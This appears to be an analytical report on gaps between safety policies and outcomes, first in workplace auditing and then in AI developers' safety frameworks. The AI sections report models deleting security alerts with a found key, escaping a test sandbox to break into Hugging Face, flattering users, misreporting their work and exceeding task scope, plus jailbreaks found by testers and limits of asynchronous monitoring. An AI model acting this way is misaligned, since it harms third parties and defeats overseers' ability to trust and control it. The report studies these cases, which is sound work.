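The professionals concentrated on administrative, demonstrated and social work. Provan and colleagues found no work aimed at reducing safety risks to workers, and report that the professionals had difficulty doing physical safety work within their organizations. Many could not state an objective for their tasks. When their advice conflicted with line managers' objectives, those objectives took priority.

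This finding is some evidence of means-ends decoupling, because the professionals were doing the work their organizations expected of them. The evidence is limited, though, because the study covered only twelve people, and two of the three researchers had devised the categories they used to sort the tasks. The study also measured the aims of the work, not its effect on injuries. Engineers and supervisors may do most of a company's physical safety work, so its absence from a safety professional's week does not mean that nobody does it.

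Safety work can also be out of proportion to the danger. Provan told the inspectors about a 26-page method statement for spraying weeds with a non-toxic product from a hardware store. The task carried so little risk that a worker could follow all 26 pages and prevent almost no harm.

### Corrections on paper and corrections on site

Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024), in *Audit masquerade*, examined audit findings and the resulting corrective actions to see whether auditors look closely at hazardous daily work or mostly at paperwork. They concluded that audits provide comfort instead of addressing serious safety problems. This is means-ends decoupling, because the auditors made their visits and issued corrections but the serious hazards remained.

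The number of corrections that change documents is only a rough guide to whether an audit is useful. At the chemical company, one auditor might have a line of the procedure changed so that supervisors lower the meter to the floor of the tank, while another might have a second signature box added to the form. Both corrections change only a document, but the first could prevent most of the poisonings. A physical correction, such as a handrail on a staircase where nobody falls, can also be worthless. To judge a correction, someone has to check what it changes in the workplace.

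OFSC's *Corrective actions and the auditing* (2022) explains that a company must submit an action plan for each corrective action report. The agency rarely closes a report on paperwork alone and generally sends someone to review the correction on site. The site visit makes it harder for a company to correct a fault only on paper, but it does not establish that the correction prevents injuries.

Earlier Australian research was just as critical of auditing. Blewett and O'Keeffe (2011), in *Weighing the pig never made it heavier*, identified five ways in which audits of safety management systems fail:

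- Workers do not take part.
- Companies produce paperwork for the sake of the audit.
- A good audit score becomes the goal in place of safety.
- People are confused about the audit criteria.
- Auditors lack independence or skill.

Blewett and O'Keeffe argue that preparing for audits distracts organizations from making the workplace healthy and safe, and that auditing has become a ritual. The problems they list include both kinds of decoupling. An unskilled auditor may not carry out the audit properly, which is a failure of fidelity. A company may also satisfy every criterion and earn a high score without becoming any safer, which is means-ends decoupling. Allford notes that rewards for individuals and sites sometimes depend on audit results, which gives staff a direct reason to pursue the score.

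### Audits before major accidents

Investigators of major accidents often find that auditors had visited beforehand. Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024), in *How audits fail according to accident investigations*, searched 44 major accident reports for statements about what audits could have done differently. They found nine types of failure, which they sorted into four groups. Auditors misjudged how serious a threat was, or did not deal adequately with known problems that were getting worse. Confusion about an audit's purpose and scope made problems harder to manage. Auditors also paid too little attention to critical hazards, sometimes because they concentrated on paperwork over operations. In the worst cases, auditors missed the threat and praised the company's performance, which the researchers call "failing silently". A silent failure may be worse than no audit if it persuades managers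 to stop looking for threats.

After the 2005 disaster at BP's Texas City refinery, an independent panel found that audits there had concentrated on compliance and on verifying that the required management systems were in place. BP did not appear to have used the audits to ensure that those systems delivered the desired safety performance. After a fire at the Buncefield fuel depot in England later that year, the British safety regulator found that auditors had checked only whether systems were in place, not whether they were "being used or were effective". Allford concludes that operators tend to check whether a site does what it says it does, not whether it does what it should.

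The Texas City finding points to means-ends decoupling, because BP carried out audits that revealed little about safety. The Buncefield audits did not test whether the systems they covered were used or effective, so they could not have detected either kind of decoupling in those systems.

Gyenes describes two more accidents. In one, management did nothing about problems that had been identified in studies and reported to it. If the company's procedures required a response, this was policy-practice decoupling. In the other, a chemical plant had been audited twice, internally and externally, and both times the auditors missed flaws in how the plant identified hazards. If the auditors followed their instructions, this was means-ends decoupling.

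All this evidence comes from places where something went wrong. Accident reports do not record the audits that prevented an accident, and investigators know in hindsight which hazard mattered. The reports can show how audits fail, but not how often they fail.

Some safety practitioners think these criticisms expect the wrong thing of an audit. When Peter Bateman asked readers of the New Zealand magazine *Safeguard* about Hutchinson's research, one replied that audits exist to provide assurance, and that people who know a process well are better placed to notice faint warnings of disaster. Another said it would be foolish to rely on audits for such warnings. A third agreed with Hutchinson, citing experience that included a death. The first two replies are a reasonable defense of auditors, but they also confirm that a board is mistaken if it treats a clean audit as evidence that a disaster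 is unlikely.

A contributor who worked in civil construction in Brisbane described a better result. After a member of the public complained, an inspector watched the site for an hour without the crew's knowledge, then introduced himself and checked the documents. The site passed, but the contributor doubted it would have a year earlier, before staff learned to adapt generic paperwork to their own site. This is only one anecdote, but it shows how work on documents could accompany better practice.

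### Criticism of Rae and Provan

*Smoke screen safety*, a post on the website SafetyRisk, accepts Rae and Provan's premise that many safety activities do nothing for the safety of work. But it rejects their four categories because, it argues, safety is about helping people tackle risk and treating them ethically, and none of the categories captures this. The disagreement is mainly about what the profession should value. It would affect the evidence if conversations that help workers judge a risk were being classified as "social" work and dismissed as display.

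*The Emperor has no clothes* (Cooper, 2020) criticizes the "New View", a wider group of approaches that includes "Safety Differently" and Safety-II. The criticism applies only partly to Rae and Provan. Rae told the inspectors that the name "Safety Differently" was unfair to people who had devoted their careers to safety. In the same talk, Provan favored the newer approach but described the traditional one as incomplete rather than wrong.

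HSSIB views formal management systems much more favorably, crediting them with transformative reductions in harm in aviation, nuclear power and rail, where regulators made them compulsory. Those industries also improved their equipment and training over the same decades, so it is unclear from their record alone how much the systems contributed.

### Injury rates at certified workplaces

Better evidence that formal systems can work comes from OHSAS 18001, a voluntary standard for safety management systems and the basis of the current international standard, ISO 45001. To be certified, a company must satisfy an outside auditor. As *Do Management System Standards Indicate Superior Performance?* points out, such standards set requirements for processes and procedures, so a certificate does not in itself show good results. If means-ends decoupling were complete, certification would have no effect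 on injuries.

Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The study covered roughly 300 certified workplaces, according to the certification company BSI. Workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones. Certification then reduced total cases by an estimated 20%, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted duties by an estimated 24%.

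The researchers separated the two effects with two standard methods. Propensity score matching estimates each workplace's likelihood of becoming certified from its characteristics, then pairs certified workplaces with uncertified ones that had a similar likelihood. Difference-in-differences then compares how much each group changed over time. Invented injury rates per 100 workers show why this matters.

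| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All uncertified workplaces | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Matched uncertified workplaces | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Certified workplaces | 4.0 | 2.8 |

Judging by the matched workplaces, the injury rate at the certified workplaces would have fallen to 3.5 without certification. It fell to 2.8, so certification reduced it by 20%. Comparing only the figures in the "after" column gives a 38% reduction (from 4.5 to 2.8), which overstates the effect because the certified workplaces were safer to begin with. Comparing them with their own past gives 30%, which still includes an improvement that would have happened anyway.

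*Enhancing OSH Performance* compared injury rates at 100 organizations with and without ISO 45001 certificates, but it did not separate the effect of certification from the tendency of safer organizations to seek it.

The estimate of 20% still has weaknesses. A company might seek certification in the same year it replaces old machinery, and matching on recorded characteristics might not reveal this. Employers also report their own injuries, and Provan recalls field workers at one company who said they reported only what they couldn't hide. According to BSI, which has an interest in the result, the reductions were similar across injury severities. Serious injuries are harder to hide, so underreporting is unlikely to explain the whole effect. Researchers in other countries have found weaker links between certification and accident rates, and sometimes none.

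If the American estimate is roughly right, it is evidence against complete decoupling of either kind, because certified companies must have carried out enough of their systems to prevent some injuries. But as with Ontario's checklist, the result fits several combinations of how faithfully the systems were followed and how well they worked. It also doesn't separate the value of the audits from the value of the systems they check.

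The certification study and the research on failed audits can both be right, because they concern different kinds of harm. Workplace injury statistics consist mostly of common events such as falls, cuts and strains, which give a company frequent evidence of what needs fixing. Fires and explosions at chemical plants are rare and often have different causes, and Allford reports a general belief that industry has made less progress in preventing them. A safety management system may therefore reduce everyday injuries by a fifth but do little to prevent disasters. To measure how well audits guard against disasters, researchers would need to count something more frequent, such as the share of known serious faults that an audit team finds without being told where they are.

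## The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute and whether AI developers follow their published frameworks

Outsiders can usually check an AI developer's conduct only by comparing documents, chiefly the company's published safety framework and the system card it issues with a model. In February 2026 a watchdog group called the Midas Project made this comparison for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and accused the company of breaking both its own framework and a California law that had taken effect about a month earlier.

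### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) rates a model "High" in cybersecurity if it removes the bottlenecks that limit large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A table lists each capability threshold with the harm that could follow and the safeguards OpenAI must then have. For High cybersecurity, these include protection against theft of the model and misuse by customers. For "large-scale internal deployment", the table also requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment".

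A misaligned model acts against its developer's intentions. If it is also good at hacking, it might turn off the monitoring meant to catch it or copy itself out of the company's systems, and it could do this even if the company never released it. The requirement therefore concerns OpenAI's own use of the model.

An appendix to OpenAI's framework lists five claims the company can use to show that a model would not cause severe harm through misalignment. OpenAI can argue that the model cannot act autonomously, that it has sound values, that it reliably follows instructions, that people and other AI systems watch it closely enough to stop it, or that it lacks the access it would need to cause such harm. OpenAI sets out the evidence in an internal Safeguards Report, and its Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient. The company's leadership makes the final decision and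 can do so without the group.

### What OpenAI did

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on February 5, 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI was not certain that the model had reached the High threshold but could not rule it out, because the model had passed all three of the company's hacking tests. In the most realistic test, the model succeeded in 12 of 15 simulated attacks on a network, compared with 8 for its predecessor. In one attack, it set off security alerts, found a key in a log, used the key to delete the alerts, and then completed the task.

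The system card describes safeguards against misuse at length. OpenAI had also been monitoring its employees' use of Codex for five months to guard against misalignment, but the monitoring was asynchronous, so it reviewed the model's actions only afterward and could not stop them. OpenAI conceded that this monitoring would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment.

In a note in the same passage, OpenAI explained why it thought it did not need one. It said it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cybersecurity capability occurred together with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability, but it also had no robust test for it and relied on other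 tests as proxies.

The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards its framework required. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their frameworks and forbids misleading statements about compliance, so the alleged failure could be illegal. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because the law requires so little. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was confident it had complied, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed that the model did not show long-range autonomy. The California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

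### Testing the two readings

The condition that OpenAI relies on appears in the column of the framework's table that describes the harm, but the column that lists the safeguards does not mention autonomy. According to the harm column, a model able to get around OpenAI's technical controls could, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", undermine the company's ability to manage every other risk.

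OpenAI's reading fits the rule's purpose. If the safeguards are meant to address a danger that only an autonomous model poses, a model that is not autonomous does not need them. The framework also calls for OpenAI to identify how harm could plausibly occur and choose safeguards on that basis.

The framework's wording favors the critics. OpenAI attached one condition to the safeguard, that the internal deployment be large-scale, and could have added long-range autonomy as a second condition in the same line. A separate table covers abilities that OpenAI is still learning to measure. Its entry for long-range autonomy calls for a misalignment safeguards report if a model is High in any tracked category. If that entry covers only autonomous models, as OpenAI's reading suggests, it already covers an autonomous model that is High in cybersecurity, and the disputed line adds little. OpenAI could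 answer that the separate table lists only "potential" responses, so the disputed line adds a requirement.

The appendix weakens OpenAI's case further. Lack of autonomy is one of the five claims OpenAI can make in a Safeguards Report, and the suggested evidence for it is a test showing that the model cannot act autonomously. A model that could not act autonomously would therefore meet the requirement without an exemption. In practice, the two readings differ when nobody knows how autonomous the model is.

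| | Critics' reading | OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the requirement | A High rating in cybersecurity | A High rating in cybersecurity and long-range autonomy |
| If autonomy is uncertain | OpenAI must show that the model is not autonomous, or that other safeguards are sufficient | The requirement does not apply until there is evidence of autonomy |
| Result for GPT-5.3-Codex | Requirement not met | Requirement not triggered |

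Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, found the wording unambiguous and concluded that OpenAI had violated its framework. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, also saw no ambiguity. *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, looked into the company's explanations and found them unconvincing.

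A reading from before the dispute is more useful because its author was not taking sides. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong about the 2025 version, listed misalignment safeguards among the consequences of a High cybersecurity rating, without mentioning autonomy. This matches the critics' interpretation, though the post qualified it with "probably".

Mowshowitz also argues that OpenAI failed to comply even under its own reading of the framework. OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level of capability, and he argues that it should have treated autonomy the same way. This is a good argument that OpenAI should have been more cautious, but a weaker argument that it violated the framework, which sets no threshold for autonomy and leaves such judgments to the Safety Advisory Group.

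The evidence on the model's autonomy was mixed. *Model Evaluation*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model completed none of a set of long simulated attacks and could not keep its reasoning coherent over several stages. But a US government testing center found that it kept making progress on difficult cybersecurity tasks over tens of hours, and OpenAI wrote that the model's results in the network simulations suggested improved long-horizon autonomy. Apollo Research, which tested the model for sabotage and deception, found low rates of covert misbehavior but a strong ability to sabotage AI research when told to. It noted that such gains may reduce confidence in safety arguments based mainly on a model's inability, which is the type of argument OpenAI made in its defense.

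The critics' reading is better, but the wording is unclear enough that a court might not adopt it. OpenAI also had time to fix the wording. *Strengthening cyber resilience* says that OpenAI was already planning, before this release, as though each new model could reach High.

If the critics are right, the release was a case of policy-practice decoupling, but full compliance might have changed very little. The Safety Advisory Group had already accepted, based on proxy tests, that the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI could have put the same tests and judgment into a Safeguards Report, and the group could have approved it. The company would then have had a much stronger claim to have followed its framework, but its employees would have been using the same model under the same monitoring.

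### The safeguards nobody disputed

OpenAI did apply the safeguards against misuse. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests, set up an automated monitor to block dangerous exchanges, tracked suspicious accounts, and required some heavy users of risky functions to verify their identity. The system card contains some evidence of how well these safeguards worked.

Hired testers then spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, which are prompting tricks that defeat the monitor on every request in a set of harmful requests. They found six, along with 14 partial ones. Other testers spent 2,151 hours looking for dangerous content that the monitor should have blocked, and found 132 cases. The UK AI Security Institute took about ten hours to write a single message that got around the safeguards on 78% of a set of prohibited requests, with up to 200 attempts per request.

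OpenAI judged that the jailbreaks did not justify holding back the release, because it would fix the known ones and users who jailbroke the model would still face monitoring and account bans. Mowshowitz replied that anyone who finds six jailbreaks should assume there are many more, and described the policy as a hope that attackers will find the process too inconvenient, but acknowledged that the policy had worked so far.

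OpenAI followed its framework in this case. The framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk and lets the Safety Advisory Group decide what is sufficient, so even a monitor with known weaknesses can pass. The results do not establish means-ends decoupling, because a safeguard that a skilled team can defeat in ten hours may still stop most criminals. Estimating the safeguard's effectiveness would require knowing how many serious attacks it prevented, which the system card does not report.

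### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked another company. Employees had been testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model in an isolated environment. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models exploited a previously unknown flaw in the only service connecting this environment to the outside, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The models had reasoned that Hugging Face might store the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its own testing.

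Johnston asked where the misalignment safeguards were now. In February, OpenAI had defended itself by saying that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, but the new models had reportedly operated on their own for days. Several experts also thought the models had reached the framework's highest level, "Critical", at which OpenAI had promised to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. In a July article on the breach, Nolan (2026) reported that OpenAI did not answer this directly and said it was conducting a review. Johnston thought a plain reading supported the experts, but conceded that the definition left room for dispute. Part of it requires a model to find exploits "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws used against Hugging Face would qualify.

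The breach also exposes a weakness in the disputed rule, which applies to large-scale internal deployment. A hacking test may not count as deployment, so OpenAI could have followed the rule as its critics read it and still run this test without a monitor that could interrupt it. The company had switched off the filters that normally prevent cyberattacks so that it could measure the models' abilities accurately. This was consistent with the framework, which calls for testing a version of the model that rarely refuses. The procedure was meant for safety, but it created the conditions for an attack on another company.

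OpenAI later reported, in a post about critical cybersecurity capabilities, that it now monitors every agentic use of its Astra model (work the model does by taking actions itself), including during training and evaluation. It said the monitors trigger a security response to interrupt dangerous activity. This addresses both the delay OpenAI admitted in February and the gap between deployment and testing.

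### Google's Deep Think and xAI's honesty threshold

A week after the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model reasons for longer. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework commits the company to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an account of the Midas Project's findings, Gallagher describes what happened when the group asked about these evaluations.

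A Google spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on the existing Gemini 3 Pro, so the earlier evaluations still applied. When asked a further question, the spokesperson said that Google had also run additional safety evaluations, which confirmed that the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card (Google's equivalent of a system card). Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this new model, and that people had used it for seven days while Google cited tests of its predecessor.

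The jump in the ARC-AGI-2 score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the benchmark does not measure dangerous abilities and a mode that reasons for longer should outscore the ordinary version of the same model. The timing of the new model card is more suspicious, but if Google did conduct the additional evaluations, it may have kept its promise to test and failed only to publish the results promptly. OpenAI had described its monitoring of GPT-5.3-Codex and admitted the monitoring's limits, which made the company easier to accuse than Google. As a result, both sides in that dispute agreed on most of the facts and argued about the rule. The rule for Deep Think was fairly clear, but outsiders could not tell what Google had done.

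The clearest breach in Gallagher's account involves xAI, because its rule set a numerical threshold. In August 2025, six months after its own deadline, xAI published a framework under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. One week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time. xAI argued that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, complied with the threshold by lying 49% of the time. Few people would call such a model honest, so the threshold does little for honesty even when xAI observes it.

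### How often developers keep their commitments

The Midas Project looks for violations, so its cases cannot show how often developers comply. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored companies more systematically, using a rubric based on the promises they made to the US government in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had the six highest scores, all at least 60%.

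These percentages measure fidelity only roughly. The researchers relied on public information, so a company that kept a promise without disclosing it would lose points. Many of the commitments were also too vague to establish what would satisfy them, and the White House had not set up a way to monitor them. OpenAI's claim of ambiguity therefore fits a wider pattern of developers making vague promises that are difficult to break. The rubric also does not measure whether the promised actions made anyone safer.

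More recently, the AI Safety Index examined changes to the promises themselves. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, uses the index to assess nine leading AI companies twice a year. The latest edition that KQED describes found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached certain danger levels. Scoring each company only against its current framework would not capture these changes, and would give a company a higher score for deleting a promise it was going to break.

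Gallagher cites a similar gap described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped prepare. The report found that the effectiveness of safety frameworks is uncertain and that outside assessments of compliance are still limited.

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin, Smart and Katila, 2023), which predates the frameworks, helps explain how promises fail inside technology companies. It applied Bromley and Powell's ideas to interviews with employees whose job was to bring ethical principles into AI products. These employees described workplaces in which policies, practices and outcomes were decoupled. They struggled to get attention for ethics because product launches took priority. Their companies rewarded measurable results, and ethics was hard to measure. Frequent reorganizations also cut them off from colleagues whose knowledge and cooperation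 they needed. Raising a problem often depended on one person's willingness to risk their standing, and the risk was greater for people from marginalized groups.

Most of this is policy-practice decoupling, since the companies had announced principles but given too little power to the people who were supposed to apply them. Difficulty measuring results can contribute to both kinds of decoupling, because a team that cannot show results will struggle to get its advice followed and to learn whether the advice is any good. Safety frameworks correct part of the problem by giving reviewers a formal place in the schedule before a launch. However, interviews with ethics staff cannot establish how risk reviewers at AI developers fare today.

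### What the state laws enforce

California's first attempt at an AI safety law, SB 1047, went further than SB 53. According to a California Assembly committee's analysis, it would have restricted the use of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. This duty concerned results, so a developer could have followed all its own procedures and still broken the law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024 and signed SB 53 the next year.

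SB 53 requires developers to publish and follow their frameworks but lets them choose the contents, so a developer that promises little has little to comply with. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Gallagher compares this with OpenAI's $730 billion valuation. The same share of a $100,000 net worth would be about 14 cents. Mowshowitz says he would not delay a release by even a day to avoid such a fine, and thinks the law's main advantage is that "OpenAI broke the law" is easier to explain than a dispute over a framework.

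SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The duty covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the type of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running when its models escaped. OpenAI therefore had no duty under the law to report the attack on Hugging Face. In August 2026, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Its proposal included monitoring models during training and evaluation. The legislative session was nearly over, and TNW's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* noted doubts about whether the changes could pass in time.

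New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It likewise requires large developers to publish frameworks and follow them, and gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). Fines for a first violation can reach $1 million. Gallagher objects that the California and New York laws let companies decide what their frameworks contain and check their own compliance.

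Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require large developers to undergo annual independent audits, the first such requirement in any state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). An auditor with access to internal records could settle a question like the one about Deep Think in a day or two by asking Google for the dated test results. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute would be harder to settle because the auditor would first have to decide what the framework meant. Establishing compliance in either case would not show whether the tests could detect a dangerous model, a limitation that workplace safety auditors have often faced too.

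### Whether enforcement leaves an ineffective rule behind

Bromley and Powell predict that outside scrutiny pushes organizations to follow their rules, but that the rules may not work. The first part of this prediction has not yet been properly tested on AI developers. SB 53 had been in force for only a month when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, and enforcement has not been strict, since the fine is small and nobody has yet had to pay it. The violations alleged in early 2026, if they occurred, show that a legal duty did not immediately close the gap between policy and practice.

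There is better evidence for a related effect, in which companies close the gap between policy and practice by changing the policy. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, it said in the system card that future versions of its framework would state more explicitly that the disputed safeguards are needed only for models that also have long-range autonomy. OpenAI may have meant this all along, but the new wording would bring the release of a model like GPT-5.3-Codex within the rules without changing how the company protects itself from one.

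Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published the Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the law's requirement. This document was separate from the company's detailed voluntary policy and much thinner. Anthropic later rewrote the voluntary policy to drop its core commitment to pause. According to Gallagher, the Frontier Compliance Framework defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, so an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed it. Mowshowitz sees the same incentive in OpenAI's case, where the law punishes a company for making good commitments and for admitting that it hasn't met them. Haack and Schoeneborn had the same concern about regulators who punish every gap between promises and conduct.

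These are only two companies, and both had commercial reasons to weaken their promises whatever California did. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, described enormous pressure to declare that the company's models lacked dangerous abilities, since admitting to them could have forced the company to slow down while competitors kept going. The policy itself created that pressure before any state enforced it. The law may have added to the pressure by making detailed promises legally risky, but nobody can yet separate its effect from that of competition.

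Gallagher would take the writing of standards away from the companies. In American financial accounting, an independent board of experts sets the rules and a federal regulator oversees the board. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a similar arrangement for AI, in which the government would specify outcomes and license private bodies to work out how to achieve them. The policy analyst Dean Ball, by contrast, has argued that SB 53 is right not to prescribe standards, because the technology changes too fast for policymakers to know which are best. OFHEO's stress test supports part of Ball's argument, since the government wrote that standard in great detail and then left it unchanged while the mortgage market changed. Hadfield and Clark's licensed bodies could revise their methods more quickly, but the government would still need a way to tell, before a catastrophe happened, whether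 they were achieving the outcomes.

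## Two OpenAI release decisions: the 2025 GPT-4o update and GPT-6.1 Astra

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, after its usual review, then withdrew it within days because it flattered people. Seventeen months later the company shelved another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, before release because it had done badly in safety tests. It is harder than it looks to tell from these two outcomes whether OpenAI's tests had improved.

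### How the flattering update passed review

The update made GPT-4o sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that this could be a safety problem, since people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

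OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

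A hypothetical example shows how changes that are harmless separately can do this. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. Each answer's total score is a weighted average of its two scores.

| Weight on the main signal | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (before the update) | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| 70% (after one change) | 7.1 | 6.9 |
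| 60% (after two changes) | 6.8 | 7.2 |

Each change reduces the weight of the main signal by ten percentage points. With either change alone, the honest answer still scores higher than the flattering one, but with both changes the flattering answer scores higher and training pushes the model toward flattery. A developer who tested the changes only separately would have had no warning of this, so the review of the combined model was very important.

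| Step in the review | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Math, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert testing | How the model seemed to experienced staff who talked with it at length | Some testers felt that its behavior was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers on high-stakes topics such as suicide | Nothing that stopped the launch |
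| User trial | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but the expert testers did not explicitly flag it. Some testers were more concerned about a change in the model's tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update that had tested well because a few people felt uneasy about it. It launched the update because users in the trial had responded well, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

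The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation) to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### Why the review missed the flattery

OpenAI apparently took all the steps that its review prescribed. The evidence comes only from the company, but its account is more credible because it is not especially flattering, since it describes managers overruling their own testers and turning out to be wrong. If the account is accurate, this is a case of means-ends decoupling, because OpenAI followed its procedure closely and the review still let through the problem that it should have caught.

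No step in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but had not made their work part of that process. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly tested whether a malicious user could do harm with the model, but here the model could harm a user with no bad intentions. OpenAI also tested for some kinds of misbehavior, including deception, but used those tests more to track progress than to block a launch.

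The user trial was misleading because it shared a flaw with the training. User approval had helped make the model flattering, and OpenAI then tested the model by measuring user approval. A larger trial would not have fixed this. Suppose users liked 70% of the old model's answers and 74% of the new one's. With ten times as many users, OpenAI could have measured the four-point gain more precisely, but it still would not have known how much came from better answers and how much from flattery.

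The expert testers were the only people in the process who did not rely on a score, and they partly detected a danger that the scores did not show. Efficacy also requires someone to act on a detected danger, and nobody did. The review's rules did not require anyone to act, so OpenAI complied with them when it launched the GPT-4o update.

The classification is different if the rule is OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The Model Spec explicitly discourages sycophancy, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. Adopting a principle without building it into the procedure that was supposed to apply it is closer to policy-practice decoupling. One release can involve both kinds of decoupling, since the review followed its own steps but those steps left out part of the company's policy.

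Monitoring after the release did work within a few days, because flattery is widespread and visible and OpenAI could restore the old model in about a day. A developer cannot count on either condition for the harms it tests for under its safety framework. A single successful attack could be the first visible sign that a model is dangerous, and withdrawing the model would not undo the damage.

### The promised changes

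OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to the release process and to improve its offline tests and user trials. It also planned an early phase in which volunteers would try some models and give direct feedback. OpenAI had not announced this update because it expected the effects to be subtle, but it said it would announce even small updates in future and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI's most important promise was to formally treat behavior problems, such as deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch. It said it would do so even if the user trial looked good and the only evidence of a problem was a rough proxy or its testers' judgment.

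A sycophancy test closes the gap that caused this failure, but it does little to catch the next unfamiliar problem. Letting testers' judgment block a launch could help with problems nobody has written a test for, but that promise is hard to verify because OpenAI did not say how many testers must be uneasy, or how uneasy, before a launch stops. Experienced testers will often dislike something about a new model, and a company that stopped for every complaint would release nothing. OpenAI therefore kept considerable discretion, and outsiders could learn how it used that discretion only when a model had good ability scores but bad behavior results.

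### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 in ChatGPT and in Codex, its software-writing tool. Zeff (2026) reported in the *Wall Street Journal* article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help. OpenAI confirmed on September 28 that it would not release the model.

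Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that GPT-6.1 Astra had regressed from its predecessor in two areas. It was more deceptive, not always telling users the truth about what it had and hadn't done. It also did worse on "scope authorization", OpenAI's term for whether a model stays within the task it was given. The model would continue without asking permission, and it sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

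These faults are serious in a model that works for long periods without supervision. If an agent deletes a file without permission, the user can restore it from a backup, provided the agent admits what it did. An agent that exceeds its task and then misreports its actions removes the user's best chance of noticing the problem. The two regressions could therefore do more harm together than either alone.

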